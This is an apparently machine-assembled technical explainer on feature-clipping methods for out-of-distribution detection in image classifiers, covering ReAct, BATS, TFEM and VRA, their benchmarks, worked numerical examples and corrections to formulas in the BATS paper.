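# Typical-feature methods for out-of-distribution detection, and whether in-distribution features are typical

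## What is out-of-distribution detection, and what is a typical feature?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained model comes from the same distribution as the model's training data. An input that does is in-distribution (ID). Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where an OOD input is usually a picture that shows none of the classifier's classes. For example, a photograph of a car is OOD for an animal classifier. Without a detector, the classifier would label the car as an animal, such as a dog or a horse. A system that detects that the photograph is OOD can decline to label it or pass it to a person.

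Many detectors are post-hoc methods, which add a test to a trained classifier without retraining it. Some alter the classifier's features, which are its internal numbers, before scoring how familiar the input is. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) proposed one such method, BATS, in *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features*. BATS keeps each feature within the range of values common in training.

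### Why classifiers are confident about unfamiliar images

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probabilities of the known classes add up to 1, which leaves none for "none of these", and the exponential turns a modest lead in the logits into near-certainty. When Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the top digit received an average probability of 91%.

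*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this behavior follows from the structure of a very common kind of network, built from linear operations and ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. When almost any input is multiplied by a growing number, it eventually stays within a single region. The gaps between its logits then grow linearly with the multiplier, and the top probability approaches 1. The theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed maximum, but it does show how large values inside a network can produce high confidence even when the input resembles no class.

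### From an image to a score

A detector computes a score for the input and accepts the input as ID if the score is above a threshold. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a statistical test on a sample of one. The null hypothesis is that the input came from the training distribution, and it is rejected if the score is low. Practitioners usually have only ID data for setting the threshold, and they customarily choose one that accepts 95% of that data. This fixes the false alarm rate at 5%, so a better score can only reduce the number of OOD inputs that are wrongly accepted.

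To see where the score comes from, follow a photograph through ResNet-50, a convolutional network that much of this literature uses. Successive layers of filters turn the pixels into a stack of channels, each a small grid of numbers that registers some pattern at each position in the picture. The network averages each grid down to one number. The result is a vector of 2,048 features, the output of the penultimate layer. The final layer multiplies this vector, h, by a matrix of learned weights, W, and adds a constant for each class, b. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, write the logits as

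f(x) = Wᵀh(x) + b

Each logit is a weighted sum of all the features, so one feature with an unusually large value can raise or lower many logits.

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, the baseline in Hendrycks and Gimpel's title: take the probability of the top class. Suppose a network with three classes gives the logits 6, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 413.5, so the maximum softmax probability is 403.4 / 413.5, or 0.976. The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, introduced, is the logarithm of that same sum: ln 413.5 = 6.02. It is always a little above the largest logit. (Liu and colleagues define energy itself with a minus sign and then use its negative as the score. Here "energy score" means that negative, so a higher value means more likely ID.)

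Lowering all three logits by 4, to 2, −2 and −3, leaves the maximum softmax probability at 0.976, because it depends only on the gaps between logits, but reduces the energy score to 2.02. The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the largest logit minus the energy score. Liu and colleagues argue that this subtraction loses useful information, since ID inputs tend to have both a higher top logit and a higher energy score. In their example, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, gave an ID photograph and a picture of a house number softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, which are nearly useless for telling them apart. The energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

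Energy is still a standard component of detection methods. *TriScore* (2026) combines it with other signals. Because some classes tend to receive larger logits on ID data regardless of the image, the method subtracts each class's average ID logit before computing the energy.

### FPR95 and AUROC

Most of the results use two measures, FPR95 and AUROC. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. AUROC is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

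In a small example, one of 20 ID images scores 3, four score 5 and fifteen score 8, while four OOD images score 1, 2, 4 and 6. A threshold of 5 accepts 19 of the 20 ID images, or 95%, and one of the four OOD images, so FPR95 is 25%. The AUROC compares every ID image with every OOD image, which makes 80 pairs. The ID image scores higher in 74 of them, so the AUROC is 92.5%.

The two measures can change by very different amounts. Suppose the four ID images that scored 5 had scored 7 instead. The threshold rises to 7, no OOD image passes, and FPR95 drops from 25% to zero, while the AUROC rises only slightly, to 97.5%. FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring few percent of ID inputs, since they set the threshold. A method that raises these inputs' scores can cut FPR95 sharply without changing the rest of the ranking much.

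Neither measure requires the score to be a believable probability. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiment with noise, the average confidence on the noise was 91%, which is far too high, but the AUROC was still 90% because real digits usually received higher confidence.

### The two main test beds

Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, assembled the first test bed. The ID data are ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes of objects, animals and plants, and the OOD data come from four other collections:

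- iNaturalist: 10,000 pictures of plants from 110 classes that ImageNet-1k lacks.
- SUN: 10,000 pictures of scenes from 50 nature-related categories, such as forest and iceberg.
- Places: 10,000 pictures from 50 categories of another scene collection.
- Textures: all 5,640 images of a set of surface patterns.

Huang and Li wanted a large test because small ones overstated how well detectors worked. When they trained networks on growing subsets of ImageNet, the FPR95 of the maximum softmax probability rose from 17% with 50 classes to 77% with 1,000.

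They chose categories that did not overlap with ImageNet by name, but some of the images still contain objects from ImageNet classes. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of many OOD sets. Leaving unclear cases aside, they found such objects in 59.5% of the Places images, 25.6% of Textures and 2.5% of iNaturalist. The Places category "hayfield" overlaps with the ImageNet class "hay", and images of the texture "striped" often show zebras. A detector that accepts a zebra image is right, but the benchmark counts this as an error. On Places, such images are common enough to make the score misleading. A detector that correctly accepted 95% of the images with ImageNet objects would have an FPR95 of at least 56%, so a detector with a much lower FPR95 must be rejecting many images it should accept.

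The second test bed is OpenOOD, a shared set of data and code. Its first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), divided OOD data in two. Near-OOD images differ from the ID images only in what they show, while far-OOD images also differ visibly in kind, as a drawing of a digit differs from a photograph of a dog. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, extended the benchmark to ImageNet and settled on these sets:

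| ID data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, MNIST contains handwritten digits, and SVHN contains house numbers. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories of the larger ImageNet-21K, and NINCO has 5,879 images that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked one by one for ImageNet objects. They also sampled images from SSB-hard, which had no such check, and found ImageNet objects in 41.6% of them.

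Zhang and colleagues found it hard to say which OOD classes resemble ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes, so they sorted the OOD datasets into "near" and "far" by how badly existing detectors performed on them. Calling a dataset near-OOD on ImageNet therefore doesn't explain why detectors do badly on it. Many methods have a setting to tune, and some earlier papers tuned it on the test images themselves. OpenOOD v1.5 avoids this by holding back separate images for tuning, with OOD classes that do not occur in the test.

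The energy score's advantage also looks more modest on the benchmark. Liu and colleagues had reported an average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 of 33% for energy, compared with 51% for the maximum softmax probability. On ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50, Zhang and colleagues measured a far-OOD AUROC of 89.5% for energy and 85.2% for the softmax score, but on near-OOD data both scored about 76%.

Newer networks have made some of these sets easy. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) ran 21 post-hoc detectors on EVA02-L, a large pretrained network. The best detector for each set had an FPR95 of 1.2% on the iNaturalist plants, 16.9% on NINCO, 25.3% on Places and 33.1% on SSB-hard. They then built a harder set from 655 ImageNet validation images that show an object from outside the 1,000 classes but were given an ImageNet label by mistake. On this set, the best FPR95 for the same network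 was 65.0%, and no combination of model and detector that they tried got below 51%.

### Batch normalization, ReLU and the typical range

A detector identifies unusual feature values by comparing them with usual ones, and many networks already store the statistics this requires. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced a layer that standardizes each channel separately. During training, the layer subtracts the channel's mean over the current batch of images, divides by the standard deviation, then multiplies the result by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. After training, it uses a fixed mean and standard deviation estimated from the training data, so the output for one image no longer depends on the others in its batch.

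Over the training data, the values that leave the layer in a given channel have a mean equal to the learned shift and a standard deviation equal to the absolute value of the learned scale. Zhu and colleagues call these two numbers μ and σ. Anyone with a copy of the network can read them from it without running any images through it. Suppose the values entering a channel have mean 10 and standard deviation 4, and the network has learned μ = 0.5 and σ = 2. An incoming value of 18 is two standard deviations above the mean, so it leaves the layer as 0.5 + 2 × 2 = 4.5.

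ReLU usually comes next and replaces each value x by max(x, 0), so the features of a ResNet are never negative. Non-negative features are no longer the norm for image networks. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) lists ten of the most accurate ImageNet models, and in eight of them the penultimate features can be negative.

Zhu and colleagues observed that the values in a channel roughly follow a bell curve over the training images, and the appendix to *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* has histograms for four randomly chosen channels of ResNet-50. They call a feature typical if it falls in the high-probability region of its channel's distribution, and extreme if it falls in the low-probability region. In practice, the high-probability region is the interval from μ − λσ to μ + λσ, where the user chooses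 λ. They call this interval the feature's typical set, but "typical range" is a safer name because in information theory, Shannon's typical set is the set of outcomes whose log-probability is close to the source's average.

With λ = 1.25, the value that the appendix gives for ResNet-50, the example channel has a typical range from −2 to 3, so the value 4.5 is extreme. The word "extreme" overstates how unusual such values are. If the values followed a bell curve exactly, 79% of them would fall within the range, and a layer with 2,048 channels would have around 430 extreme values at each position of an ordinary training image.

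BATS moves each extreme feature value to the nearest end of its typical range before the network computes the energy score, much as ReAct had earlier capped large features at a common ceiling. The method assumes that ID inputs produce mostly typical feature values, and that extreme values do the score more harm than good because they were too rare in training for the classifier to model well. The second assumption could be false even if the first is true. A very large feature value may be noise, but it may also be the best available evidence of whether the picture shows a known class.

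## How does clipping features to their typical range change the score?

Clipping limits how much any one feature can add to a logit. The energy score is close to the largest logit, so clipping greatly lowers the score of an input whose high score comes from a few very large features. It doesn't change the score of an input whose features are all within their typical range.

### ReAct: one ceiling for every channel

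Sun and colleagues arrived at ReAct by plotting the mean and standard deviation of each penultimate-layer feature in ResNet-50 for ImageNet images (ID) and iNaturalist plant images (OOD). The means were almost the same across features for ImageNet, but they varied widely for the plants, and some were far above the ImageNet level. The feature means for SUN, Places and Textures also had a long tail of high values.

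A few such peaks can produce a large logit for some class even if the picture shows no known class. ReAct therefore replaces each feature x with min(x, c), using the same c for all 2,048 channels, and computes the logits and energy score from the clipped features. Features below c stay unchanged, however low they are. Sun and colleagues set c at the 90th percentile of the features on ID data, which is 1.00 for ResNet-50. Clipping also lowers the tenth of ID features above c, but it lowers OOD features by more on average.

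Clipping the features reduced the energy score's average FPR95 on the ImageNet test bed from 58.4% to 31.4%. FPR95 fell by more than 30 points on iNaturalist, SUN and Places, but by only 6 points on Textures. With MobileNet-v2, a small network for mobile devices, the average fell from 62.4% to 45.0%. The gains were smaller for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR, where the average fell from 71.9% to 59.6% with CIFAR-100 and from 35.6% to 32.9% with CIFAR-10.

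The height of the ceiling matters a great deal, as the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet show:

| Percentile used for the ceiling | c | Average FPR95 | Accuracy on ID images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | – | 58.4% | 75.1% |
| 99 | 2.25 | 44.6% | 75.1% |
| 95 | 1.50 | 35.4% | 74.8% |
| 90 | 1.00 | 31.4% | 73.8% |
| 85 | 0.84 | 34.1% | 72.9% |
| 80 | 0.72 | 41.5% | 71.9% |
| 65 | 0.50 | 74.6% | 67.1% |

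Capping only the top 1% of ID features gives half of the total gain. The benefit shrinks when the ceiling is set below the 90th percentile, and at the 65th the detector is much worse than with no ceiling. Sun and colleagues chose the percentile using images of random noise in place of OOD data, so they did not tune it on the test sets. Clipping slightly lowers classification accuracy, but the network can avoid this loss by labeling accepted images from their original features.

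"ReAct: Out-of-distribution Detection With Rectified Activations" offers batch normalization as one plausible cause of the peaks, because the layer's stored mean and standard deviation come from ID data and don't match OOD data. Recomputing these statistics on a batch of OOD images removed the peaks and gave an average AUROC of 97.1%, compared with 93.0% for ReAct and 86.2% for plain energy. This wouldn't work as a detector, since it needs a batch of images already known to be OOD. Batch normalization also cannot be the whole cause, because networks trained with group or weight normalization had similarly irregular features on OOD data. ReAct helped there as well, reducing FPR95 from 66.3% to 51.6% with group normalization and from 50.3% to 26.8% with weight normalization.

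### BATS: a range for each channel

Zhu and colleagues objected that OOD features do not always have the pattern that motivated ReAct. In a WideResNet, the channel means for Tiny ImageNet images were lower and varied less than those for the other datasets. They argue instead that the classifier handles rare values badly, which does not depend on what OOD features look like.

The name BATS stands for "Batch Normalization Assisted Typical Set Estimation". For one image, the method works as follows:

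1. Read each channel's μ and σ from the batch normalization layer.
2. Choose λ and compute the two ends of the typical range, μ − λσ and μ + λσ.
3. Run the image through the network up to this layer, and call a channel's normalized value y. If y is above the range, replace it with μ + λσ. If it is below, replace it with μ − λσ. Otherwise leave it alone.
4. Pass the clipped values on through the rest of the network to obtain the logits.
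5. Compute the energy score from these logits, and accept the image as ID if the score is above the threshold. The threshold has to come from ID images scored in the same way, since clipping changes their scores too.

The method needs no retraining and no OOD data, apart from whatever the user needs for choosing λ.

The formula printed in the paper differs from step 3. It compares μ ± λσ with the value *before* normalization, although μ and σ describe the values after it. In the earlier example, a channel's incoming values have mean 10 and its typical range is −2 to 3. Normalization turns an incoming value of 10 into 0.5, which is inside the range. The printed formula would compare 10 itself with the range and replace it with the upper end, 3. The surrounding text describes bounding the layer's output, so the comparison must use the normalized value.

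The lower end of the range often has no effect. If the normalized value in the same channel is −4, BATS raises it to −2, and ReLU then turns it into zero, as it would have done anyway. The lower end changes the result only if it is above zero, which requires μ to be larger than λσ. In all other channels, BATS amounts to a ceiling like ReAct's, but at a height that suits the channel. (For the ImageNet experiments, Zhu and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth function that differs from it noticeably only near zero.)

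It is not entirely clear where the clip belongs in ResNet-50. The paper's equations describe a batch normalization layer followed directly by ReLU, but a ResNet-50 block adds its own input to the output of its last batch normalization layer before applying ReLU. The network then averages each channel's grid into one number. If the clip acts on the normalization layer's output, the addition can push a value back out of the range. If it acts on the features that reach the final layer, μ and σ no longer describe the values being clipped. Zhu and colleagues describe both clipping the normalization layer's output and rectifying the penultimate layer's features. For reimplementing BATS, the code is a better guide to the placement than the equations. It is part of EasyRobust, a library for research on robust image models.

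### A worked example

Suppose a network has three channels and two classes, A and B. Every channel has μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, and λ is 1.25, so the typical range is 0.375 to 1.625. The weights of class A are (2, 1, 0), those of class B are (0, 0.5, 1.5), and the added constants are zero. Three inputs arrive:

| Input | Features | Logits A, B | Energy score | Clipped features | New logits A, B | New energy score |
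|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ID | 1.5, 1.2, 0.4 | 4.20, 1.20 | 4.25 | 1.5, 1.2, 0.4 | 4.20, 1.20 | 4.25 |
| OOD | 0.2, 0.3, 4.0 | 0.70, 6.15 | 6.15 | 0.375, 0.375, 1.625 | 1.13, 2.63 | 2.83 |
| Rare ID | 0.6, 0.5, 3.2 | 1.70, 5.05 | 5.08 | 0.6, 0.5, 1.625 | 1.70, 2.69 | 3.00 |

Before clipping, the OOD input has the highest score of the three. Nearly all of it comes from the third feature, which adds 1.5 × 4.0 = 6 to the logit of class B. Clipping reduces that contribution to 1.5 × 1.625, or about 2.4, and the score falls from 6.15 to 2.83. The ordinary ID input has no feature outside the range, so its score stays at 4.25 and is now well above the OOD input's.

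BATS also raises the OOD input's two low features to 0.375, which slightly increases both logits. With only the upper limit of 1.625, the score would have been 2.73, so the lower limit makes detection slightly harder here. The lower limit would help if those features had negative weights.

Clipping can also lower the score of an ID input, as the last row shows. Say the third channel responds to stripes, and the picture is a close-up of a zebra, which belongs to class B. The value 3.2 is then good evidence for the class, but clipping reduces it to the same value as the OOD input's 4.0. The zebra's score falls from 5.08 to 3.00, so a threshold of 4, which accepts the ordinary ID input, would reject the zebra as OOD.

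The harm depends on how common such pictures are. FPR95 allows the detector to reject 5% of ID inputs, so if fewer than 5% resemble the zebra, the threshold can stay near 4 and FPR95 does not reflect the loss. If they are more common, the threshold must drop to 3.00, which is less than 0.2 above the OOD input's score.

### Results on ImageNet

Zhu and colleagues tested BATS on the four OOD datasets that Huang and Li assembled, using networks already trained on ImageNet. These are the FPR95 values for ResNet-50, with the energy score throughout:

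| OOD data | Energy alone | With ReAct | With BATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 46.65% | 17.77% | 12.57% |
| SUN | 61.96% | 25.15% | 22.62% |
| Places | 67.97% | 34.64% | 34.34% |
| Textures | 56.06% | 51.31% | 38.90% |
| Average | 58.16% | 32.22% | 27.11% |

The average AUROC was 85.82% for energy, 92.95% for ReAct and 94.28% for BATS. BATS lowers energy's average FPR95 by 31 points, and ReAct lowers it by 26 with a single ceiling. More than half of the 5-point difference comes from Textures, where ReAct helped least. The two methods perform almost equally on Places. Many Places images contain ImageNet objects, so both methods must be rejecting a good number of images that they should accept.

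The ranking was the same for two other networks. With DenseNet-121, the average FPR95 was 50.9% for energy, 35.5% for ReAct and 29.5% for BATS. With MobileNet-v2, the figures were 60.0%, 46.7% and 41.1%. BATS also did better than the other detectors on eight versions of ResNet-50 trained to withstand small deliberate changes to their input.

However, some of the margin over ReAct may come from tuning λ. Zhu and colleagues list a value for each network and training set but do not explain how they chose these values.

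KNN and ViM, two detectors that look at the feature vector as a whole, did far worse than BATS on average. KNN measures the distance from an input's features to its k-th nearest neighbor among the training images, and had an average FPR95 of 54.0%. ViM combines a score from the feature space with the logits, and had an average FPR95 of 68.6%. On Textures, though, KNN had an FPR95 of 11.8% and ViM 16.6%, against 38.9% for BATS. The features of texture images evidently differ from those of ImageNet images in a way that a score based on clipped logits mostly misses.

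### Other scores

Clipping happens before scoring, so BATS can be combined with any score that uses the network's output. Zhu and colleagues tried four: the maximum softmax probability, energy, ODIN and GradNorm. ODIN divides the logits by a large constant and slightly alters the input before taking the softmax. GradNorm uses the size of the gradient of a training loss, which measures how strongly the loss would respond to changes in the network's weights. The average FPR95 over the four OOD datasets was:

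| Network and score | Alone | With ReAct | With BATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, maximum softmax probability | 63.2% | 58.2% | 52.8% |
| ResNet-50, ODIN | 56.2% | 43.7% | 38.2% |
| ResNet-50, energy | 58.2% | 32.2% | 27.1% |
| ResNet-50, GradNorm | 40.1% | 26.8% | 21.5% |
| MobileNet-v2, maximum softmax probability | 74.8% | 74.5% | 63.2% |
| MobileNet-v2, ODIN | 57.8% | 56.4% | 47.3% |
| MobileNet-v2, energy | 60.0% | 46.7% | 41.1% |
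| MobileNet-v2, GradNorm | 41.8% | 34.2% | 29.3% |

On average, BATS improved every score more than ReAct did. Its best result came with GradNorm, which is slower to compute because it needs gradients. On ResNet-50, BATS improved the energy score three times as much as the softmax score. A likely reason is that when clipping lowers all the logits of an OOD input together, the energy score falls but the softmax score does not.

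Newer detectors still build on clipped features. *Catalyst* (2026) supplements energy, ReAct and other scores with information taken from each channel's grid before the network averages it. It reduced the average false positive rate by 22.25% on ImageNet with ResNet-50.

### Where in the network to clip

Zhu and colleagues tried clipping at each of ResNet-50's four blocks of layers. Without clipping, the average FPR95 was 58.2%. Clipping in only one block gave 59.1% for the first, 57.6% for the second, 53.8% for the third and 27.1% for the fourth. Clipping in all four gave 26.1%, one point better than clipping in the fourth alone, but they decided the improvement was not worth the extra complexity.

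They attribute this to the early layers responding to edges, colors and other general patterns, which ID and OOD images share. When they plotted the features of ImageNet and iNaturalist images in two dimensions, the two groups overlapped in the early blocks and separated only in the last block.

The comparison is not quite even because they clipped the early blocks much more gently. They used λ = 5 for the first two blocks, 2 for the third and 1 for the fourth, since tight limits early on might disturb the later layers. (Elsewhere they give 1.25 for ResNet-50, with identical results.) If the values were normally distributed, about one in 1.7 million would lie outside the range with λ = 5, compared with about one in three with λ = 1. The small effect in the early blocks is therefore weak evidence of what strong clipping would do there.

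Sun and colleagues had run a similar test with ReAct, where clipping early in the network made detection worse than not clipping. Capping the first block's output raised the average FPR95 from 58.4% to 84.8%, and capping the third block's output raised it to 63.9%. Only capping the last block's output improved detection. Both experiments favor clipping late in the network.

### A harder set: ImageNet-O

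ImageNet-O contains natural photographs that show none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes but are known to mislead standard classifiers. With ResNet-50, Zhu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 35.0% for the maximum softmax probability, 48.6% for energy, 50.9% for GradNorm, 56.7% for ReAct and 64.5% for BATS.

The softmax score did worse than random guessing, and energy did about the same as guessing. Clipping added information, since it turned a score that could not rank these images into one that ranks the ID image first in 64 of 100 pairs. But a detector that gets the other 36 wrong would still be of little use in practice.

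### Networks without batch normalization

BATS takes its ranges from batch normalization layers, which many networks lack. For those networks, Zhu and colleagues propose a variant called TFEM, which estimates each penultimate-layer feature's mean and standard deviation from a sample of training images and then clips as before. With 1,500 ImageNet images and λ = 1, TFEM lowered the average FPR95 on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, from 32.2% to 25.3% for the energy score and from 45.8% to 33.0% for the softmax score. The gain for energy is much smaller than on ResNet-50, but the energy score without clipping was already far better on ViT-B/16.

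On ResNet-50, where TFEM can be compared directly with BATS, TFEM reduced the average FPR95 of energy from 58.2% to 39.0%, while BATS reached 27.1%. Both methods clip to a mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation, so the result evidently depends on where and how one measures the range. The difference is large enough that the uncertainty about where the clip is placed in ResNet-50 also matters.

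### Accuracy of the clipped network

Clipping could also change which class the network predicts. With λ = 3, the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet rose from 74.548% to 74.610%, which is 31 more correct images out of 50,000. It rose by similarly small amounts on most kinds of blurred, noisy or compressed images.

These figures show that mild clipping is harmless, but they do not cover the much tighter range used for the detection results. The ceiling that gave ReAct its best detection lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. As with ReAct, a system could avoid any such loss by using the clipped features for detection and the original features to predict the label.

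### CIFAR and the losses on Tiny ImageNet

For the CIFAR experiments, Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The OOD data were SVHN's house numbers, Textures, scenes from a collection called LSUN, and Tiny ImageNet, which contains small photographs of 200 kinds of objects. BATS had the best average FPR95 in all four cases. On Tiny ImageNet, however, it made the energy score worse in all four:

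| Network and training set | Average: energy | Average: ReAct | Average: BATS | Tiny ImageNet: energy | Tiny ImageNet: ReAct | Tiny ImageNet: BATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 37.01% | 33.84% | 29.96% | 15.18% | 22.80% | 17.75% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 40.95% | 36.15% | 33.26% | 17.58% | 18.85% | 25.17% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 70.20% | 58.12% | 52.73% | 40.12% | 45.62% | 44.41% |
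| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 67.58% | 65.02% | 62.60% | 40.87% | 42.07% | 41.93% |

The largest loss was with the WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, where FPR95 rose from 17.58% to 25.17%. ReAct also made the score worse in every case, so the problem is not specific to BATS. The problem doesn't show in the averages because the gains elsewhere were larger. For example, BATS reduced FPR95 on SVHN from 54.0% to 38.4% with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

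In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues attribute the losses to bias, meaning that clipping shifts the feature distribution and discards some information the classifier needs. To support this, they varied λ for the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. FPR95 on Tiny ImageNet fell from 31.78% with λ = 2 to 17.75% with λ = 3 and 15.10% with λ = 8. They conclude that a suitable λ removes the problem, but say they kept λ = 3 because a practical detector must use one setting for all OOD data.

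The experiment supports the view that tight clipping causes the loss, but it does not show that BATS can help on Tiny ImageNet. The best setting for this dataset, λ = 8, makes the typical range so wide that hardly any value should be clipped, and the result is only 0.08 points better than energy without clipping.

Their measurements suggest a more specific reason for the loss. Tiny ImageNet was the dataset whose features had lower means and varied less in the WideResNet. If few of its features are extreme, clipping barely changes its images' scores and mainly lowers the scores of ID images with large features. The scores of those ID images then move closer to those of the OOD images, as the zebra's did in the example.

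## Why could discarding extreme values improve detection?

Clipping helps, which is surprising because it discards information. The best rule for the original features is at least as good as the best rule for clipped features, since a detector can always clip the original features and then apply the rule for clipped ones.

Clipping can therefore help only if the score uses the original features badly. Suppose a feature equals 2 on every ID image, 0 on half of the OOD images and 6 on the other half. If the score is the feature's value, an ID image outscores half of the OOD images, so the AUROC is 50%. Clipping the feature at 2 makes the OOD images at 6 tie with the ID images. A tie counts as half a win, so the AUROC rises to 75%. No detector can exceed that AUROC using the clipped feature. But with the original feature, a detector that accepts only the value 2 would make no mistakes.

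The energy score has a similar weakness, because a large feature with positive weights raises the score however implausible its size. Zhu and colleagues found that the distance-based detector KNN did far better than BATS on Textures, which shows that the energy score leaves much information unused.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that the best test compares how probable the features are under the ID distribution with how probable they are under the OOD distribution. Nobody knows the OOD distribution in advance, and the explanations of clipping differ mainly in their assumptions about it.

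### Variance and bias in the BATS analysis

Zhu and colleagues explain the benefit through the spread of ID features. They assume that a channel's values on ID images follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Clipping these values to μ ± λσ multiplies their variance by

C(λ) = erf(λ/√2) − 2λφ(λ) + λ²(1 − erf(λ/√2))

Here erf(λ/√2) is the share of values within λ standard deviations of the mean, and φ(λ) is the height of the standard normal curve at λ. The first two terms come from the values inside the range, and the third comes from the clipped values, which all end up λσ from the mean.

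Clipping also changes the mean after ReLU, by

(λ(1 − Φ(λ)) − φ(λ))σ

where Φ(λ) is the share of a standard normal distribution below λ. The change is always negative, and its size is the average amount by which the values exceed the ceiling. The formula holds only if the typical range includes zero. If the whole range is above zero, clipping also raises some low values, and the mean changes less.

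Three of the settings that Zhu and colleagues used have very different effects under these formulas:

| λ | Where they used it | Share of values clipped | Variance multiplied by | Change in mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | MobileNet-v2, ImageNet | 69% | 0.13 | −0.23σ |
| 1.25 | ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 21% | 0.66 | −0.05σ |
| 3 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 0.995 | −0.0004σ |

For the earlier example channel with μ = 0.5 and σ = 2, setting λ to 1.25 reduces the standard deviation from 2 to 1.63 and lowers the mean after ReLU by 0.10.

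The paper's formulas contain two minor errors. The middle form of equation 10, which gives the change in the mean, lacks a factor of 1/√(2π) before the exponential. Without it, the change at λ = 1.25 would be −0.33σ instead of −0.05σ. The last form is correct. The appendix also gives the derivative of C as 2λ erf(λ/√2), when it should be 2λ(1 − erf(λ/√2)). Both expressions are positive, so a tighter range still means a smaller variance.

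According to the argument, these formulas matter for detection because a detector's threshold depends on the distribution of ID scores. Rare extreme features produce unusual scores, which make this distribution harder to estimate. Clipping reduces the variance, which makes the threshold more accurate, but it also changes the features, which introduces a bias. A moderate λ should therefore work best.

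This could matter to someone who sets a threshold from a small sample, but it does not explain the benchmark results. BATS raised AUROC on ImageNet from 85.8% to 94.3%, and AUROC does not require choosing a threshold. A smaller variance also does not by itself separate ID from OOD images. For example, halving every feature would cut the variance by 75%, more than BATS does at λ = 1.25, but it would not change how images rank by their largest logit if no constants are added to the logits.

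The analysis's main gap is that it describes only ID features. Whether clipping helps depends on how it changes ID features compared with OOD features, but the formulas are the same for any OOD data.

### A longer tail in OOD features

To explain ReAct, Sun and colleagues model ID features as a normal distribution with its negative values set to zero. They assume OOD features vary more and are positively skewed, meaning they have a longer tail of high values. Under these assumptions, capping feature values lowers the OOD mean more than the ID mean.

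Greater variation is enough to produce this effect, even without skew. Suppose that before ReLU, a channel has a mean of 0.5 on both kinds of image, but a standard deviation of 0.5 on ID images and 1 on OOD images. After ReLU, the means are 0.54 for ID and 0.70 for OOD, because ReLU sets negative values to zero and the wider distribution has more of them. Capping values at 1 then lowers the ID mean by 0.04 and the OOD mean by 0.20, making both 0.50.

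### VRA: the best change to a single feature

If the aim is to widen the gap between the ID and OOD means, a ceiling may not be the best way to do it. Xu, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *VRA*, looked for the function g that does this best while changing ID features as little as possible. They minimize

E_in[(g(z) − z)²] − 2k(E_in[g(z)] − E_out[g(z)])

where z is the original feature, and E_in and E_out are averages over ID and OOD data. The first term penalizes changes to ID features, the second rewards a wider gap, and k sets the balance. (The paper calls this weight λ, but it has nothing to do with the width of the typical range.) The only assumption about the distributions is that the averages of the features and of their squares are finite.

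For each value of z, the expression is quadratic in g(z), so the best function has a simple form:

g*(z) = z + k(1 − p_out(z)/p_in(z))

Here p_in(z) and p_out(z) are the densities of the value z in ID and OOD data. Values that are more common in ID data increase by at most k, while those more common in OOD data can decrease by any amount. With k = 1, a value of 3 that is four times as common in OOD data becomes 3 + 1 − 4 = 0, and a value of 1 that is half as common in OOD data becomes 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5.

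Xu and colleagues estimated the two densities from histograms, with ImageNet as the ID data and several OOD datasets. The resulting function suppresses low and high values and amplifies those in between. Their practical method, VRA, approximates this function by setting values below a lower threshold to zero, capping values above an upper threshold, and leaving the rest unchanged. A variant, VRA+, also adds a constant to the middle values. They chose the settings using images of random noise in place of OOD data.

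With ResNet-50 and the energy score, they measured these FPR95 values:

| OOD data | Energy alone | ReAct | VRA | VRA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 55.7% | 20.4% | 15.7% | 15.5% |
| SUN | 59.3% | 24.2% | 26.9% | 23.5% |
| Places | 64.9% | 33.9% | 37.9% | 34.6% |
| Textures | 53.7% | 47.3% | 21.5% | 19.7% |
| Average | 58.4% | 31.4% | 25.5% | 23.3% |

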